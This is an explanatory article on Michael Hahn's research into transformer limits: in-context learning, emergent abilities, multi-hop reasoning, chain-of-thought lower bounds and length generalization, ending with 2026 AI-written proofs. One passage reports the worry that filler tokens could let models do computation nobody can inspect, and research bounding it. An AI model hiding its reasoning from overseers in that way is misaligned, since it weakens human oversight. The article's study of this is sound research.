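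Xie and colleagues' concepts form a fixed family. When they trained a small transformer on five concepts and gave it prompts from five new ones, in-context learning failed. Hahn and Goyal keep the idea of inference but let the predictor choose among all the processes the grammar can assemble, including combinations that are rare in training. They also point out that Xie and colleagues' explanation requires similar text about different people or things to appear side by side in training documents. Iteration complexity generalizes that assumption.

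Researchers have since applied the Bayesian approach to larger models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses it to connect learning from a prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors directly.

### Experiments with artificial text

To see whether real transformers behave like the ideal predictor, Hahn and Goyal built artificial worlds, usually with 30 objects and ten random functions that map objects to objects. They trained GPT-2-style models with 14, 21, 42 and 85 million parameters, using 500 million tokens for each kind of text, and passed over the data up to 20 times. The models then had to work out each test task from the prompt alone, with no further training, although the first kind of text in the table below already had the format of the simplest test prompts. The results for the largest model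 were:

| Training text | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| Lists of inputs and outputs for one function | only applying a single function |
| Text from five fixed random processes, adapted from Xie and colleagues | none |
| Text from a new random process for each document | above chance on some tasks, but not on classification or composition |
| Text from short random programs | above chance on every group of tasks, near-perfect on the simpler ones |

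The random programs could loop over objects, introduce a new variable related to an existing one, and use if-then-else conditions. When Hahn and Goyal removed loops or variable introduction, 21-million-parameter models showed no in-context learning. Removing conditions did no noticeable harm, even on tasks whose definitions contain "or". These results agree with the theory, which requires repetition and a way to relate one object to another.

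Hahn and Goyal approximated a task's description length by counting the elementary conditions in its logical definition. As predicted, tasks with more conditions tended to need longer prompts. Learning was harder in worlds with more functions, but not in worlds with more objects. Copying ready-made prompts from the training data does not explain the results. When Hahn and Goyal removed every training document that contained a valid test prompt with at least four examples (fewer than 0.02% of documents), accuracy across tasks followed much the same pattern.

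They also made sure that no training program contained both of two particular functions. On most tasks that required both, the models did almost as well as on other tasks, and accuracy dropped significantly only on some of the most complex ones. But even the largest model could not apply one of the two functions to the output of the other in one step, while the smallest could when it used chain of thought, writing the intermediate object before the answer. Writing that object after the answer helped only the larger models, and it helped them less. Chain of thought also worked for compositions of three and four functions, which no model could do directly.

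In 2023, Hahn and Goyal also tested text-davinci-003, an early commercial model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, on reversing, shifting and swapping letters in random strings. Accuracy rose with prompt length, and it rose sooner for simpler tasks. Writing the intermediate step before the answer again worked better than writing it after. These results gave the theory early support from a model trained on real text, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

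### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

In the artificial worlds, accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance for a long stretch of training and then rose sharply, while the loss on the training text fell smoothly. Neither theorem predicts this pattern, because both concern a predictor with unlimited data and capacity, which has no size or training curve. The theorems show which tasks can be learned from a prompt and roughly how many examples are enough, but not at what scale a real model acquires the ability.

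The jumps resemble the emergent abilities that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps can come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability of about *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, it improved smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of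 which score an answer as either right or wrong.

Multiplying probabilities over several digits cannot explain most of Hahn and Goyal's jumps, because the answers were usually single tokens. A smooth change could still look sudden when the right token becomes more probable than the alternatives. But after about 70 million tokens, it rapidly became easier to read off from the 21-million-parameter model's activations which functions related the most recent objects, and many of the abilities emerged around then. In Hahn and Rofin's PARITY experiments, the loss dropped suddenly, and because loss is a continuous measure, changing the metric would not remove that jump.

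Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but others remain. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different reason for real thresholds, which is that a transformer with too few layers cannot solve certain retrieval tasks. Some abilities therefore need a minimum depth, but this result does not establish that crossing it causes the jumps reported for large language models.

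### The data and depth needed to combine facts

A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" requires two hops, because the model must find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a study that Hahn co-led, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured what it takes to answer such questions without chain of thought. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on every fact about 500 invented people with 20 relations and on some of the possible questions, then tested it on the rest.

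| Hops | Training questions that were enough | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many questions, accuracy was 5% for three hops and 6% for four. The number of questions required rose about tenfold with each hop, although it was a shrinking share of those the model could have seen. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, though they tested only three values. They explain it by the number of possible combinations of relations, which multiplies with each hop. A further experiment supports this explanation: when they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 questions.

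On a smaller set of people and relations, larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same amounts of data as the 12-layer one. Starting with two-hop questions and adding harder ones in stages, however, reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Mixing all the questions from the start gave only modest gains.

Yao and colleagues also found that the trained model looks up one person after another in successive layers. Shallower models did worse. Accuracy on three-hop questions in the smaller set was 13% with two layers, 55% with three and 100% with four. The ability therefore depends on depth but does not appear all at once at a critical size.

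They proved that the number of layers *L* must satisfy

$$L\;\geq\;\frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

for some sets of relations, where *k* is the number of hops, *p* the bits of numerical precision, *d* the width and *H* the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on which person the question names. The required depth grows in proportion to *k*, but very slowly. For a model with width 768, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the formula does not demand a second layer until *k* exceeds about 1.2 million. The need for four or five layers in the experiments must therefore come mainly from the method that training finds, not from this bound.

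### How a pretrained model combines examples

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), another project from Hahn's group, investigated how in-context learning works in Gemma-2 2B, a language model that Google trained on ordinary text. The researchers used five simple tasks, including naming capitals. To find which connections between positions in the prompt matter, they replaced the information passing along a connection with information from a prompt of random words and checked whether the model could still do the task.

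A simple circuit would process each example separately and then combine the results at the end of the prompt. On three tasks, this circuit alone kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy, but on naming capitals and capitalizing words it kept less than 60%. Adding connections between examples brought every task to at least 90% with ten examples. These connections mostly carried information about what kind of thing the inputs and outputs were, such as countries and cities. Unlike a classical induction head, the final combining step did not favour examples similar to the query.

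Connections between examples mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. In turning verbs into the past tense, "put → put" is also consistent with copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was right 95% of the time, but the circuit that processed examples separately was right only 56% of the time, and most of its errors were copies. An ideal predictor would rule out copying after one clear counterexample, but if each example is evaluated separately and the results are combined, the ambiguous majority can outweigh the counterexample. Gemma comes closer to the ideal because the ambiguous examples change how it represents the clear ones, and the clear ones then override the ambiguous ones. The experiments don't show whether Gemma favors explanations with short descriptions, as Hahn and Goyal's predictor does.

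### Why training builds features that do not help at once

To infer the structure of a text, a model often needs information that doesn't help it predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can still produce this information. They split the training signal for a feature (a piece of information that the model represents at some position) into three parts. Direct learning reinforces the feature because it improves the prediction of the next token. Pre-caching reinforces it because it helps at later positions, which can attend back to it. Circuit sharing produces it as a by-product of learning the feature for other positions where it is useful, because the model applies the same parameters at every position.

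When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching, models could not learn a toy task that needs two attention layers in sequence. The first layer's output helps only when the second layer uses it at a later position, so only the loss at that later position can train the first layer to produce it.

They also studied a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. It represented squares that affected the next legal moves better than squares that did not, but it represented both better than chance. Pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed measurably to its representation of the squares that did not affect the next legal moves, while direct learning did not. This may explain why earlier researchers found that such models have a fragile representation of the board.

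The results for ordinary language were mixed. Small models trained on children's stories learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with or without pre-caching, but their loss was much higher without it (3.29 against 2.53). In Gemma 2, features related to code and other formal text were more likely to depend unusually strongly or unusually weakly on pre-caching. Features that depended strongly on it contributed less than others to predicting tokens further ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's ability to anticipate later tokens comes mainly from features it already needs for the next one rather than from planning.

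## When step-by-step reasoning is reliable

Hahn and Goyal's error bound gives one reason why an intermediate step helps a model work out a task from a prompt. Hahn and Rofin give a reason why intermediate steps also help with tasks a transformer learns in training. Their Theorem 7 concerns a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If a transformer writes down the machine's state after every symbol, the average sensitivity of each written step stays below a constant, however long the input is.

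For PARITY, the two states are "even" and "odd". On the string 1101, the transformer writes odd, even, even, odd, and the last state is the answer. Each state depends only on the previous state and the current bit, whereas a direct answer depends on all four bits.

When each step has low sensitivity, the theory no longer implies a sharp minimum. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these running states and found that sharpness was low even at lengths around 300 and rose little as the strings grew, unlike in their results for direct answers.

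Theorem 7 limits how many tokens matter at each step, but it doesn't cover how the model finds them. To write the tenth state, the transformer must look up the tenth bit, which is about as many positions back as the string is long. Because that distance varies with the input, as it does in copying, a model that learns the lookup on short strings may fail on longer ones.

### How many steps a task needs

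Writing out the running states takes one token per bit. Hahn coordinated a project in which Amiri, Huang and colleagues asked whether a shorter chain of thought could work (*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, 2025). They assumed hard attention, in which each head copies from a single position.

The proof extends Hahn's 2019 argument. Fixing some of the input bits makes each written token depend on only a few of the remaining bits. If the number of written tokens grows more slowly than the input length, fixing a few more bits per token determines every token, including the answer, while many input bits remain free. This is impossible for PARITY, because flipping any free bit must change the answer. The number of written tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input length.

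| Task | Steps must grow at least as fast as | Growth that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Multiplying two *N*-bit numbers | *N*, even for the middle bit alone | *N* log *N*, for the whole product |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network with *E* links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

The construction in the second row uses the Fourier transform and is much shorter than ordinary long multiplication, which takes about *N*² steps. The middle bits of a product are the most sensitive. When Amiri and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without written steps, accuracy fell in the middle of the answer even where the model predicted both ends perfectly. With the Fourier-based steps, small transformers succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 digits.

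Another experiment shortened the chain for PARITY by keeping only every *k*-th state, on strings of up to 500 bits. The models could still do the task until *k* reached about 3. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote chains whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

Filler tokens are a poor substitute for written reasoning steps. Other researchers had found that models sometimes benefit from writing a meaningless token, such as a dot, many times before answering. This raised the worry that models could do extra computation nobody can inspect. Amiri and colleagues proved that under hard attention, the number of dots needed for PARITY grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Dots also helped much less than written intermediate states in their experiments.

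The lower bounds apply to the worst-case input and hold only for hard attention. They cannot hold in the same form for soft attention, since Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer computes PARITY without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention allows shorter chains that models can also learn in training.

### From fixed depth to any computation

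Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass, without written steps, can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates may include threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

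PARITY is in TC⁰, so this limit does not explain why transformers struggle with it. Evaluating a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is probably outside TC⁰, and so is tracking five objects through a series of swaps. The second task is an example of state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation as it changes. Both tasks are among the hardest in NC¹, so they lie outside TC⁰ if the two classes differ. NC¹ circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

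As far as is known, it is still a conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. AI systems proved another famous separation in November 2026, which Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That result concerns circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication, and it does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

Writing out steps removes the limit in principle, because each new token gives the transformer another pass. Earlier researchers had proved that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer program can, given enough steps. Those proofs assumed hard attention, but Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved the same result for soft attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*.

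A transformer that reasons step by step can simulate a counter machine, which has a fixed set of states and a few counters that it can change and compare with zero. To test whether the input has an even number of ones, such a machine can start with the number of ones in a counter and repeatedly subtract two, accepting if it reaches exactly zero. The transformer writes one token per subtraction. It does not have to store the counter's value, because it can calculate it by counting the ones in the input and subtracting twice the number of tokens written so far. C-RASP programs can do this kind of counting.

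The same construction shows when the method is also learnable, meaning that Huang and colleagues' idealized learner will extend it to longer inputs. It is learnable if the input repeats a single symbol, consists of blocks in a fixed order (all the *a*'s, then all the *b*'s), or belongs to a task where order does not matter. For arbitrary inputs, counts lose too much information about order. For example, no C-RASP chain of thought can recognize palindromes. Jiang and colleagues restore full generality by adding a relative positional encoding, a fixed rule that adjusts the attention between certain pairs of positions. The same rule works for every task, but developers have not used this encoding to train language models.

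In their experiments, they trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, including recognizing primes and checking products, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested them on inputs of 201 to 300 tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7% when numbers were written as repeated symbols, and 100% when they were written in binary with the special encoding. Without that encoding, accuracy on binary numbers was 64% to 95% at the training lengths and zero at the longest lengths.

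### Why the format of the steps matters

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, including Hahn, examines chains of thought with the positional encodings that models normally use. Its first theorem shows that if the vocabulary is finite and a C-RASP[pos] program can generate the chain of thought, the task is still in TC⁰, no matter how many steps the chain has.

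The message that passes from an input of *N* tokens to the written steps has a length proportional to log *N*, by the same argument that ruled out copying. There are therefore only polynomially many possible messages, so a TC⁰ circuit can compute the message and look up the final answer in a table, without going through the steps.

A transformer that writes out its steps can thus express any computation, but for problems outside TC⁰ it is not guaranteed to learn a method that works at every length. Like Huang and colleagues' earlier result, the theorem does not predict failure at any particular length.

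The second theorem shows that two format changes avoid the limit. The first puts a unique marker, or signpost, after each input token. These markers come from a vocabulary that grows with the input, and they let the model find an item by matching its marker instead of by its distance. The second format change records both the old and the new value each time a value changes.

Suppose a box first holds an apple, and the log records apple → book, book → apple and apple → cat. Finding the latest entry is a last-occurrence task, which C-RASP cannot do at every length. But the model can give each object one point if it was in the box at the start, add one for each change to it, and subtract one for each change away from it. The apple scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the book 1 − 1 = 0 and the cat 1, so the box holds the cat. This calculation needs only counts, so the order of the entries doesn't matter.

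With both changes, the idealized learner can extend any computable task to longer inputs. The number of written steps grows only in proportion to the simulated machine's running time plus the input length. Real models have finite vocabularies, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with a context window of *N* tokens needs only about *N*/2 markers.

To test the idea, researchers trained small transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and evaluated them on inputs up to length 60. For PARITY, models that wrote the running state after every bit failed on longer strings, even though each step has low sensitivity. Models using the value-change format succeeded at twice the training length. In this format, the model starts with "even" and writes a new state only when it meets a 1, so 1101 gives even, odd, even, odd. The model can stop when it has written one more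 state than there are ones, and it never has to look up a particular bit.

Markers greatly improved results on nested formulas. On the task of tracking five objects, models with markers performed well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the value-change log improved performance further. These results average the best three training runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run would do worse. With training lengths of up to 50, only one run on the five-object task generalized to longer inputs, which Kraus and colleagues attribute to too little training.

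They then prompted three open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompts contained five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as markers, and the problems ranged in length from 10 to 30. Markers generally improved accuracy on formulas and object tracking, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions. For the formulas, however, the markers also showed the order of evaluation, which gave the models part of the solution. In a third test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing out any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each variable's old and new value.

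### Hahn's public statements

Hahn's public claims are broader than his theorems, although some of the broadest wording is not his. Saarland University's press office wrote that his team had proved that current networks make systematic errors which neither more training data nor better prompts can eliminate. The statement appears in *Why does AI struggle with logical thinking?* (2025), a press release about a €1.4 million grant from the German Research Foundation.

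The evidence supports the claim about data better than the claim about prompts. Training on more text of the same lengths is unlikely to teach a model to copy repetitive strings of every length. But a user can prompt the model to write out steps, and then the limits on a single pass no longer apply. In their experiments, Kraus and colleagues improved accuracy by changing only the prompt.

The release also describes a test in which several people pass two books around and the model must work out who has each book at the end. Accuracy fell as the number of exchanges rose. Hahn says current models "are poor at handling changing conditions". The work on state tracking would lead us to expect this result, but the press office did not give accuracy figures, name the models, or mention whether they could reason in writing.

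Hahn made a stronger claim about logic, saying that "AIs are not yet capable of thinking logically" and that the systematic application of logical rules is "currently beyond the reach of today's neural networks". None of his theorems implies this. Many logical tasks have low sensitivity or a C-RASP program, and he proved with Jiang and colleagues that written steps can in principle carry out any computation.

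Transformers have difficulty with tasks in which changing almost any bit of a typical input changes the answer. The press office describes Hahn's result too broadly in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Computational linguist Michael Hahn awarded the prestigious Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize*, which does not quote him. According to the press office, he proved that transformers fail at tasks in which every part of the input is relevant. But every bit is relevant to whether a string contains only ones, and Amiri and colleagues use that task as an example of what a single attention head can do.

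By September 2026 Hahn's wording was more cautious. idw's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026) announced €1.5 million from the European Research Council for REALM, a five-year project on reliable reasoning. Hahn said that language models "still struggle with sequences of interdependent events", especially when the information comes from several sources. His example was a staff rota that depends on when materials arrive and which production steps need them. He wants a theory that can predict and prevent such errors. His claim about reliability fits his papers much better than the claim that models cannot reason logically.

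### The mathematics of 2026

About a year later, AI-written mathematics made the claim about logic out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Writing such proofs requires applying logical rules systematically and at great length.

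It does not contradict Hahn's theorems. Some of them limit what a transformer can do in one pass of fixed depth, but these systems write long chains of reasoning and use tools. Others concern methods that are correct for inputs of every length, whereas a proof is a single finite text. Checking also allows the model to be less reliable. If only one in a hundred attempts at a lemma succeeds, a proof checker will reject the other 99, so their errors never reach the finished proof.

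The checker guarantees a proof's logic, but not the quality of the explanation around it. In an example from October, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a Lean-verified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the problem for years. She found the paper close to unreadable without AI help, with claims scattered throughout and citations that were often irrelevant.

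Staff rotas and medical histories, two of Hahn's examples, usually have no such checker. A model can still avoid the weakness by writing a program that records who has each book after every exchange, because the computer then keeps track instead of the model.

It is less clear how well current models track such changes without a program. Kraus and colleagues prompted three models that are well behind those of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer systems comes from the copying tests, in which frontier models became less accurate as strings got longer. Copying is one of the two operations that Kraus and colleagues identify as barriers to longer chains of thought, but a model can fail to copy thousands of arbitrary symbols and still follow a few dozen exchanges. A direct test would repeat the book-passing task on current models with more and more exchanges, and compare their immediate answers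 with those they give after writing out steps in different formats.
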